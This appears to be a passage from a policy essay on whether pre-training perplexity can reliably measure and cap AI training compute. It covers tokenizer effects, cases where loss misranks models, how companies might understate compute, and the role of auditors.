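Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's tokenizer produces more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose one model splits 1,000 characters into 250 tokens with a loss of 0.80 each, for a total of 200, while another splits the same text into 320 tokens with a loss of 0.70 each, for a total of 224. The second model has a lower loss per token but predicts the text less well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters solves this, and Ivanov also used a measure that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

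Tokenizers may affect even OpenAI's own trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that OpenAI's figures don't correct for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI also tested its models on a small amount of text from its own codebase, and critics suggested this could favour recent models trained more heavily on code. Ivanov's results make the concern about code less worrying, because web text, code and other material gave similar answers for open models.

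A more accurate model can also have a higher loss than a less accurate one, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose two models choose between two possible tokens. The first is right 90% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 99.9%. The second is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 80%. The first has a loss of 0.69 and the second 0.50, because the formula heavily penalises confident mistakes.

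A company could exploit such weaknesses to hide training compute. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, however capable it was. Kaplan gives subtler examples, such as changing the learning rate at the end of pretraining or using a different training objective. Making loss worse costs a company very little because customers don't pay for low loss, whereas making benchmark scores worse would mean selling a weaker product or lying about it.

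These tricks all make a model look less trained, so they would help an understated figure pass the check. A company that wanted to exaggerate its compute would need to lower the model's loss instead, perhaps by training on the test text. Ivanov avoided that problem by using text written after the models' training data ended.

Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set, but competent auditors would have to inspect the training data and code for manipulation. Customers of closed models normally can't run the base model, so they would have to accept the company's measurement. Kaplan also supports embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. With access to the training records, they could count the FLOP directly instead of inferring it from perplexity or benchmark scores.
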